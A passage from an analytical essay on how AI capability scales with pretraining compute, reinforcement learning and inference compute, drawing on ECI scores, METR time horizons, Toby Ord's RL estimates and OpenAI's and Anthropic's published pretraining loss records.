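The models of late 2025 and 2026 are another large improvement, but most of their compute figures are missing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026. Anthropic cited a "large increase in capabilities" when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and has no figure that would place any of these three models above it. Many people take the three as proof that larger pretraining runs are producing better models again, and they may be right, but the available compute figures can't confirm it. Outsiders have guessed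 at parameter counts from prices and from the chips available to serve the models, but calculating training compute also requires knowing the amount of training data.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that capability doesn't depend simply on the size of the training run. According to McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute. The Claude models released between February and July 2026 score 13 to 23 points above Grok 3. Mythos could have used more than 10^26 operations, since McCandlish's account covers only most of the 2026 models.

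### An exchange rate between compute and task length

Several people have tried to turn such cases into a general rate, using METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's measurements with Epoch AI's compute estimates and fitted

time horizon ∝ C^0.694

Ten times the compute went with a horizon about 5 times longer (10^0.694). The fit was much better with only the four GPT models, and the exponent fell to 0.509, so ten times the compute went with a horizon 3.2 times longer.

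Neither number isolates the effect of compute, as the author acknowledges with "kind of" in the title. The author attributes the 5× to ten times the compute plus an unknown improvement in methods over the same period. To hold methods fixed, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, also inferred horizons from benchmark scores, and arrived at an exponent of 0.454.

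Results from Ho and colleagues allow another estimate. They found that the horizon grows as e^(3.69 × capability), and that the capability of Llama models rises by 0.168 units for each unit of ln *C*. Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168 gives 0.62, so by this estimate the horizon grows as *C*^0.62.

| Estimate | Exponent | Longer horizon from 10× compute | Compute to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, all models | 0.694 | 4.9× | 2.7× |
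| Ho and colleagues, two fits combined | 0.62 | 4.2× | 3.1× |
| Forum post, four GPT models | 0.509 | 3.2× | 3.9× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, within families | 0.454 | 2.8× | 4.6× |

A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 1.5 to 2.3 doublings of the time horizon. A capability step takes roughly three to five times more compute if it means one doubling, and between 28 and 160 times more if it means a tenfold longer horizon.

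The comparison that best controls for methods gives the lowest exponent, as one would expect if better methods account for part of the apparent effect of compute in the forum post. With the slope of the Llama 3.1 family alone, Ho and colleagues' figures also give 2.8×, but the two estimates are only partly independent because they rely on the same models.

Whitfill and colleagues also saw the line flatten for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters changed from one size to the next. Adjusting for this with Hoffmann's formula removed only part of the bend. The ECI scores of the same family flatten too. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the compute and added 10 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion took six times the compute and added 3.5 points. The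 90% intervals of the two larger models overlap, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

### Separating compute from everything else

Compute, data and methods improve together, so a fit across released models can attribute a gain to the wrong one. In the forum post, release date predicted task length better than compute did. The post's example is Qwen2-72B, which took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks. It scores 12 points higher on the ECI than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about the same gain as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 operations, but newer models did better than older ones with the same compute.

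In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the largest attempt to separate the effect of compute from other causes. They modelled the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The models had no reasoning training and were released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for developer and release period, they estimated that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a score from 50% to 69%. They conclude that higher compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

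That conclusion depends on the doubtful compute figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2-70B, the best model in their earliest period, and use LifeArchitect.ai's estimate, which makes the increase in compute about 5,000-fold. At the slope they estimated, scaling then accounts for a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the 2.5 that occurred. If GPT-4.5 instead took ten times GPT-4's compute, the same slope gives 1.9, about three quarters of the actual gain. With that compute, the slope of 0.47 they found for major developers' larger models gives 1.1, less than half. They still found scale to be the main source of frontier progress when they left out LifeArchitect.ai's figures for proprietary models, but that analysis excludes GPT-4.5.

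The lower slope for large models may reflect diminishing returns, but it could also come from bad data. Random errors in compute figures make any fitted slope too shallow, and the errors are largest for large proprietary models. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Using such figures to measure the return on compute is also circular, because they already assume a relationship between compute and scores. Epoch AI does not estimate compute for reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

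Differences in efficiency between models can also outweigh a tenfold increase in compute. Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency in Mertens and colleagues' data used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A single pair of models, such as GPT-4.5 and its predecessor, is therefore weak evidence of the general rate.

Still, in these cases a tenfold increase in pretraining compute continued to produce a measurable improvement, roughly 5 to 15 ECI points, up to a few times 10^26 operations. The cases don't support the idea that pretraining had stopped working by 2025. Developers could also get gains of the same size without the extra compute, so using ten times more is one way to achieve a capability step but not a necessary one.

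It is harder to tell whether each capability step needs the same multiple of compute as the last, because that requires comparing at least two successive steps on one scale. OpenAI's models come closest to allowing this comparison. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about seven times the compute raised the ECI score by 13 points, and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, about ten times the compute raised it by 11. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The two gains are 17 and 8 points at the top of that interval, and 8 and 17 at the bottom, so the return on compute could have either halved or doubled between the two steps.

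## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking as a test of paradigm change

The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 shows what more pretraining can do. Developers can also improve models with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. This is the only recent case in which a new training method has let capability rise without more pretraining. It is therefore the best available test of how a new paradigm affects the compute needed per capability step, both when the method is new and after developers have scaled it up.

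### Learning from checked answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem, and each earns a reward based on whether its final answer is right. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

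Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

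Because the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to show the model how to reason. If attempts that check their own work or try a second approach succeed more often, training makes those habits more common. These attempts are also longer, so the model learns to use more inference compute well. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens of thinking in most runs and cut off longer attempts by inserting a phrase that ends the thinking, because uncontrolled growth in length makes training slow and unstable.

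Toby Ord has tried to separate the effect of RL training itself from the effect of longer thinking. In an early reasoning model he examined, RL noticeably improved performance even when answer length stayed the same. But it also let the model use about 30 times as many tokens productively, which contributed much more.

### A tenfold saving in pretraining

Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which helps explain how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough because the data are limited and the saving varies by benchmark.

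GPT-5 scores 12.4 points above GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 11.4 points above it. OpenAI could in principle have achieved both gains by giving GPT-4.5 the same RL as GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough problems to train the model on. Larger models take longer to write each attempt at a problem, so every experiment needs more compute. OpenAI was also under time pressure because Anthropic's models were already better at coding.

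Models with similar pretraining loss give a cleaner comparison, because RL comes after pretraining and cannot change that loss. The table uses figures from Kaplan's post, as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index, whose scores are close to the ECI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
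| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first of the three to use reasoning. Some of o3's gain may still come from a large pretraining run, if OpenAI trained it partly on GPT-4.5's outputs.

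The change took little compute at DeepSeek. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for the experimental model R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model, scores 6.6 ECI points above DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier. Ho and colleagues' slope for Llama models implies a gain of about 9 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about five times as much pretraining compute for the same gain.

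Much of this saving in training compute comes from using more compute each time the model answers. Ord cites two estimates, one by Epoch AI and one from Andy Jones's 2021 work on game-playing programs, that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, thinking for 30 times as many tokens is equivalent to using about ten times the training compute (30^(2/3) ≈ 10), which is the whole saving that Epoch AI estimated. The numbers come from different models, so the close match is partly luck, but it fits Ord's view that RL mattered mostly because it made long thinking useful.

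By Hoffmann's split, a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute to produce. An answer with 30 times as many tokens then takes nine or ten times as much compute, and the developer needs that extra compute for every answer. Epoch AI finds a similar trade-off among released models with the best accuracy for their speed, where halving the error rate typically makes a model 2 to 6 times slower.

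### The break in the ECI trend

If RL had only reduced the pretraining needed by a constant factor, capability would have jumped once and then grown at its old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such breaks by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted later models' results from those of earlier models. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

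Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as a curve with a sudden break, so the acceleration may have been gradual. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison, so the analysis could have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

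Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier grew by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart. If the older line had continued to June 2026, it would have been about 18 points below the newer one. The initial difference accounts for about a quarter of that gap and faster growth for the rest, so a single, constant reduction in the compute needed for a given capability cannot explain it. Developers must have kept adding RL compute, improving their methods, or both.

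nostalgebraist's argument that each company sped up only once starts from the timing. The 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's rate of progress did not roughly double until late 2025. METR puts that speed-up at about twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and thinks AI systems' help with research probably caused most of it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. nostalgebraist finds this odd, because the industry's frontier has not sped up twice and reached four times its original rate. If large-scale RL simply reached Anthropic a year late, one cause would explain both breaks.

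Epoch AI's published scores support parts of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months after GPT-4's release, then by almost 8 within five weeks, when o1-mini came out. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, so the break in late 2025 would have to come from scaling up RL, not from starting to use it. OpenAI's progress may also have sped up a second time. Its best score rose by 13 points a year between o1-mini and October 2025, and by 21 points a year from then to April 2026. Extending the period to mid-August removes that second speed-up, because none of the later OpenAI models in the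 data had beaten April's GPT-5.5 Pro.

RL is unlikely to be the only cause. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) interprets the break in Anthropic's trend as a jump from its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. RL cannot have lowered that loss directly.

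### What more reinforcement learning costs

In October 2025 Ord estimated how capability grows with RL compute, starting with a chart that OpenAI published alongside o1. The chart plots accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, against RL compute in one half and inference compute in the other. The compute axes have no numbers, but both are logarithmic and seem to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

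The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute, or 10,000 times more RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3 fits this rate. It shows accuracy on another version of the contest rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, the last of them from o1 to o3.

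Ord then estimated that if 100 times more pretraining compute improves a model as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, getting the same improvement from RL would take about a million times more RL compute. By the same conversion, matching the forecast's tenfold step in pretraining compute would take about a thousand times more RL compute.

Ord's explanation is that RL provides very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues describe, an attempt can run to more than 14,000 tokens, and the only feedback is whether it was right or wrong. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

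These poor returns did not matter while RL was a tiny part of training. The table shows how the extra compute needed for a tenfold increase in RL changes as RL grows, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the last tenfold step in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

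A thousandfold increase in RL compute adds only 10% to total training compute if RL starts at 0.01% of pretraining. If RL starts at 1%, the total grows 11-fold, which is no better than scaling up pretraining. If RL starts equal to pretraining, the total grows 500-fold. Ord took a chart from the launch of Grok 4 as a sign that xAI's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute by July 2025. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL at the leading companies that would add little to total compute.

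### How far to trust Ord's estimate

Ord read these rates off charts by eye, but the 10,000-fold figure doesn't depend much on how precisely he read them. If accuracy rises in a straight line, the o1 chart implies that going from 20% to 80% takes 4,300 times more RL compute. If the log-odds of a right answer rise in a straight line, which suits a percentage better, it takes 11,000 times more. The o3 chart implies 7,400 times more under the first assumption and 4,500 times more under the second.

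The larger doubts are about what the charts represent, since they cover one contest and one company's methods. They show what happens when OpenAI scales RL compute, but a larger budget might be best spent scaling RL together with the pretrained model. OpenAI may also have changed other things between o1 and o3. Ord's further check, that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, works only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and he inferred that from the pattern he was testing. The Grok 4 chart has no numbers on it.

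The ECI gives an independent check on Ord's rate for one step, from o1 to o3. By that rate, ten times more RL compute should add 3 to 4 ECI points, about a third of the gain from ten times more pretraining compute. RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, according to Khatri and colleagues, and the score rose by 4.4 points. Ord's rate was therefore about right for that step, though other improvements could have contributed to the rise.

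Ord's rate predicts later progress much less well. From October 2025 to June 2026, the best ECI score rose by 12 points. If RL compute alone had produced that gain at Ord's rate, it would have had to grow by a factor of between 1,600 and 12,000 in eight months. RL compute could not have grown that much if it was already close to pretraining compute. So Ord may be right about how much additional RL compute improves models, but developers found other ways to progress, such as better RL methods, better pretrained models or longer thinking.

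### Ceilings in controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues studied RL scaling under controlled conditions, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and they measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had held back. The success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve in compute *C*:

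R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the starting success rate, and *A* is the ceiling the rate approaches with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Ord's reading of the o1 chart corresponds to a *B* of about 0.3 if the success rate starts near zero and the ceiling is 100%. The table compares that curve with a steeper one chosen for illustration.

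| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of possible gain, B = 0.3 | Share of possible gain, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 100 | 80% | 99% |

On the steeper curve, the first two tenfold increases add 41 points each and the next adds 8. A developer who extrapolated from the first two would greatly overestimate the gain from the third.

When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling on the success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. With the old arithmetic, no amount of extra compute would have reached 0.55. A numerical fix can therefore raise the ceiling without being a new learning paradigm. Other choices, including the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. As with LSTMs and Transformers, the method that looked better in a short run was sometimes worse in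 a long one.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This forecast is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it covers only a doubling of compute, whereas Marin's registered forecast of pretraining loss covered a factor of 300.

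The ceiling also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) summarizes later ScaleRL experiments in which a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer answers and larger batches of attempts also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. Further RL gains may therefore require more pretraining and more inference compute, not just longer RL runs. Researchers are still working out how best to divide the compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, covers the compute spent on generating attempts.

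Developers can also raise the ceiling by giving the model new kinds of tasks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has several thousand RL environments, the settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Buying more chips doesn't replace the work of building them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale RL compute tenfold every four months, and suggests that the time needed to build environments is one reason they didn't scale it faster.

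### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov provides a way to estimate how much models improve without better pretraining. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data. A simple formula using that loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores.

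Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. The ratio of these rates is Ivanov's 52% (35% to 75%), and it barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other data.

At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a gain of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase every 16 to 20 months. Models kept making this progress for a year and a half after the first reasoning models appeared, so the initial jump cannot explain all of it. But RL compute was probably growing over the same period, and Ivanov's method does not control for that. The method also cannot separate the effect of RL from the effects of longer thinking or training on the outputs of stronger models. If open-weight developers were learning from closed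 models, part of the 6.9 points would be catch-up progress.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed frontier models. The sample left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used. The ratio also moved more when the sample included only one developer's models, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Taken at face value, the figure means that about half of the progress came with better pretraining, so RL weakened the link between pretraining and capability but did not remove it.

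### What a step costs once reinforcement learning is large

These results allow a rough answer to whether RL changed the slope in the toy formula. Suppose that gains from pretraining compute *P* and RL compute *R* simply add up, and that RL works at Ord's rate, so that a thousandfold increase in *R* is worth a tenfold increase in *P*:

score = a + b · log₁₀(P) + (b/3) · log₁₀(R)

While RL uses a tiny share of compute, a step of *b* points takes little extra compute. Raising *R* from 0.01% to 10% of pretraining is enough, and it increases total compute by only 10%. Once RL uses a large share, the best split is three quarters pretraining and one quarter RL, whatever the total. Multiplying total compute by *m* then adds (4/3) · *b* · log₁₀(*m*) points, so a step takes 10^(3/4), or about 5.6, times as much compute.

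Even if RL's returns are as poor as Ord estimates, RL would modestly lower the compute multiple per capability step, as well as providing a large one-off reduction in compute. The multiple returns to ten if the model reaches a ceiling and developers cannot supply new tasks. It also stays near ten for abilities that RL does not improve, which may include many whose results programs cannot check. A new method that initially needed as little compute as RL did could make a capability step in 2027 take almost no extra compute, but the step after it could still take 5 to 10 times more.

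## The pretraining loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining at the leading companies from finished models, in which its effects are mixed with those of reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking. On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, and on December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, so outsiders could in principle use the two records to estimate how much compute each cut in loss now takes, but neither company gave the training compute of each model.

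### What OpenAI measured

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI staff had relied on this kind of test for years. In Lockwood's transcript of the podcast on GPT-4.5, one staff member calls the internal codebase their best held-out test and mentions a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

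The table lists the values that overfeed.news and oaoage report. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 41% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
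| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was close to GPT-4.5. Loss was far lower by GPT-6.2, and it is lower still in an unreleased model from November.

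The long flat stretch partly reflects how OpenAI built its products. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes them as modifications of one another, with reasoning models made by further training existing base models (the models that pretraining produces). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI reused its pretraining. The flat stretch therefore probably contains fewer pretraining runs than points on the chart, and it doesn't show that OpenAI kept making larger runs without success.

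### How sharp the break is

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. At the faster rate, loss drops by about 0.12 between February and November.

The size of the speed-up depends on how the slow period is described. METR puts it at between 4 and 10 times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The average for the slow period also combines two very different rates. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, a rate of at least 0.06 a year. Over the next two years it hardly changed. The 2026 pace is seven times the average of the earlier years, but at most about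 two and a half times the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's chart places models by release or evaluation date, according to the caption Raschka gives for it, and companies can wait a long time before releasing a model. GPT-4.5's training data, for example, stopped 16 months before its release. If OpenAI has since shortened such delays, loss would appear to fall faster on the chart than it did in the laboratory.

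### Why an unchanged scaling law predicts a slowdown

Under the scaling laws described earlier, if compute grows by the same factor each year, loss falls by a smaller absolute amount each year. Suppose reducible loss starts at 0.40, the exponent γ is Hoffmann's 0.155 and compute grows fivefold a year. Loss then falls by 0.088 in the first year, 0.069 in the second and 0.054 in the third. This is why Cotra and Denain say standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

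The size of the surprise does not depend on the exact constants. If *G* is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ γ · (L − E) · G

At the start of 2026, the loss *L* of OpenAI's models had barely changed for years. If γ and the floor *E* were also unchanged, a sevenfold faster fall in *L* required *G* to be seven times as large. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would have had to grow about 130-fold a year (2^7) instead. The required growth increases further as *L* approaches *E*.

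So either effective compute suddenly grew much faster, through larger runs or better methods and data, or OpenAI's loss stopped following the old law.

### The compute an unchanged law would demand

Rearranging the scaling law gives the multiple of effective compute, *m*, needed to go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂:

m = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

For the drop in loss in 2026, L₁ is about 0.90, the level of o3, and L₂ is about 0.76. OpenAI has not published *E* or γ for its test. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 cannot apply because it is higher than every loss in the record. Code is more predictable than web text, and OpenAI splits it into different tokens.

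If the floor is 0.5, reducible loss falls from 0.40 to 0.26, which takes 16 times more effective compute at Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155. The next table varies these assumptions. Its last column gives the compute multiple for a further fall in total loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities.

| Assumed floor E | 0.90 to 0.76, γ = 0.155 | 0.90 to 0.76, γ = 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.69, γ = 0.155 |
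|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 5× | 2× |
| 0.3 | 6× | 14× | 3× |
| 0.5 | 16× | 74× | 8× |
| 0.6 | 58× | 540× | 41× |
| 0.7 | 2,400× | 170,000× | impossible |

These figures are illustrative, and they range too widely to be evidence for or against a tenfold step. OpenAI's older models narrow the range somewhat, if outside estimates of their compute are right. GPT-4 took about seven times as much compute as GPT-3.5. With γ at 0.155, a sevenfold increase removes 26% of reducible loss. Loss actually fell by 0.08, so GPT-3.5's reducible loss was about 0.31 and the floor is about 0.68. Lowering loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would then take about 800 times as much compute. GPT-4 probably also had better methods than GPT-3.5, in which case the floor is higher and the multiple is larger.

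The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute but lowered loss by only 0.034. If that was 30% of the reducible loss, the floor for GPT-4.5's methods is about 0.80, and no amount of compute would have taken them to 0.76. OpenAI has already gone below that floor.

If a model at 0.90 took about as much compute as GPT-4, a 16-fold increase means a run of about 3.4 × 10^26 operations, which is smaller than Grok 4's. An 800-fold increase means 1.7 × 10^28, over 30 times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Larger runs alone could therefore explain the 2026 fall only if the floor is well below what the older models suggest. Otherwise, unless the measurements are misleading, much of the fall must have come from better methods or data.

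### A backlog of compute and research

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives the most ordinary explanation, calling it the "null hypothesis to beat" and arguing that METR should have included it. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used chips it had been unable to use for pretraining. gw treats the failures as common knowledge in the industry. The public timeline fits this account. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5, then code-named Spud, "a new base" and "a new pre-train" (quoted in *GPT 6*, LifeArchitect.ai). According to gw, he also described it as two years of research coming to fruition.

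This explanation works if the floor is near 0.5. If OpenAI's pretraining runs grew fivefold, which is one year of normal growth for the largest runs, better methods and data had to supply a further gain of about 3.2×. Two years of research would give 3.6× at the 1.9× a year that Patel and Han measured in small models. If OpenAI had two full years of missed compute growth to make up, the 25-fold increase alone would have taken loss from 0.90 to 0.74. The explanation works less well with a floor of 0.68, because even a 25-fold increase in compute and a 3.6× gain from research would together give a 90-fold improvement, about a ninth of what the fall in loss would need.

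The order of events is also a problem. GPT-5.5 was supposed to show the results of the two years of research, but its loss was close to that of GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. Over four fifths of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 came after GPT-5.5. It may have matched GPT-4.5 with a much smaller run, in which case the research did make training more efficient and the larger runs came next. gw allows five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put a company's largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one. Without compute figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, this explanation is a guess.

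If gw is right, the sudden fall in loss is mostly OpenAI catching up after scaling late. Loss would have declined more steadily if OpenAI had scaled up on schedule, and the 2026 pace should not last once it has caught up. The fall could easily be consistent with the forecast that each step needs ten times more compute.

### Better data and help from AI

Better training data could also explain a sudden fall, especially on this test. Patel and Han found that data improved compute efficiency 12-fold in six years, or about 1.5× a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise only 2.3× in two years. But their figure covers general benchmarks, and OpenAI's test consists entirely of code. A developer that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, can lower this loss sharply without improving predictions of other text as much. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous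 choices that could still bring gains.

AI systems' help with research is another possible explanation, and METR thinks it caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. AI systems would help in the same ways as human researchers, by producing better methods, better data and fewer failed runs. Loss falls by the same amount whoever finds the improvement, so the record can't separate this explanation from gw's. However, research done by AI could keep accelerating, whereas the backlog in gw's explanation would run out.

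### Whether the fall is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes the results depend more on the style and subject of its text. It also makes each loss less certain, though using the same text for every model cancels some of the error.

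The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a more specific concern. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cut the same file into 1,184 tokens and the total stayed at 900, the loss per token would be 0.76. The new tokenizer alone would produce the entire drop in loss recorded in 2026, without any improvement in the model.

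An effect of that size is possible. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on Wikipedia text and found that tokenizer differences could change measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 lowers perplexity by 13%.

However, the tokenizer change OpenAI is known to have made was to a larger vocabulary, from about 100,000 possible tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were better relative to GPT-4 than their losses suggest, and the flat stretch is partly an artefact of the new tokenizer. The later fall would still be real unless OpenAI changed tokenizers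 again in 2026, this time to one with shorter tokens.

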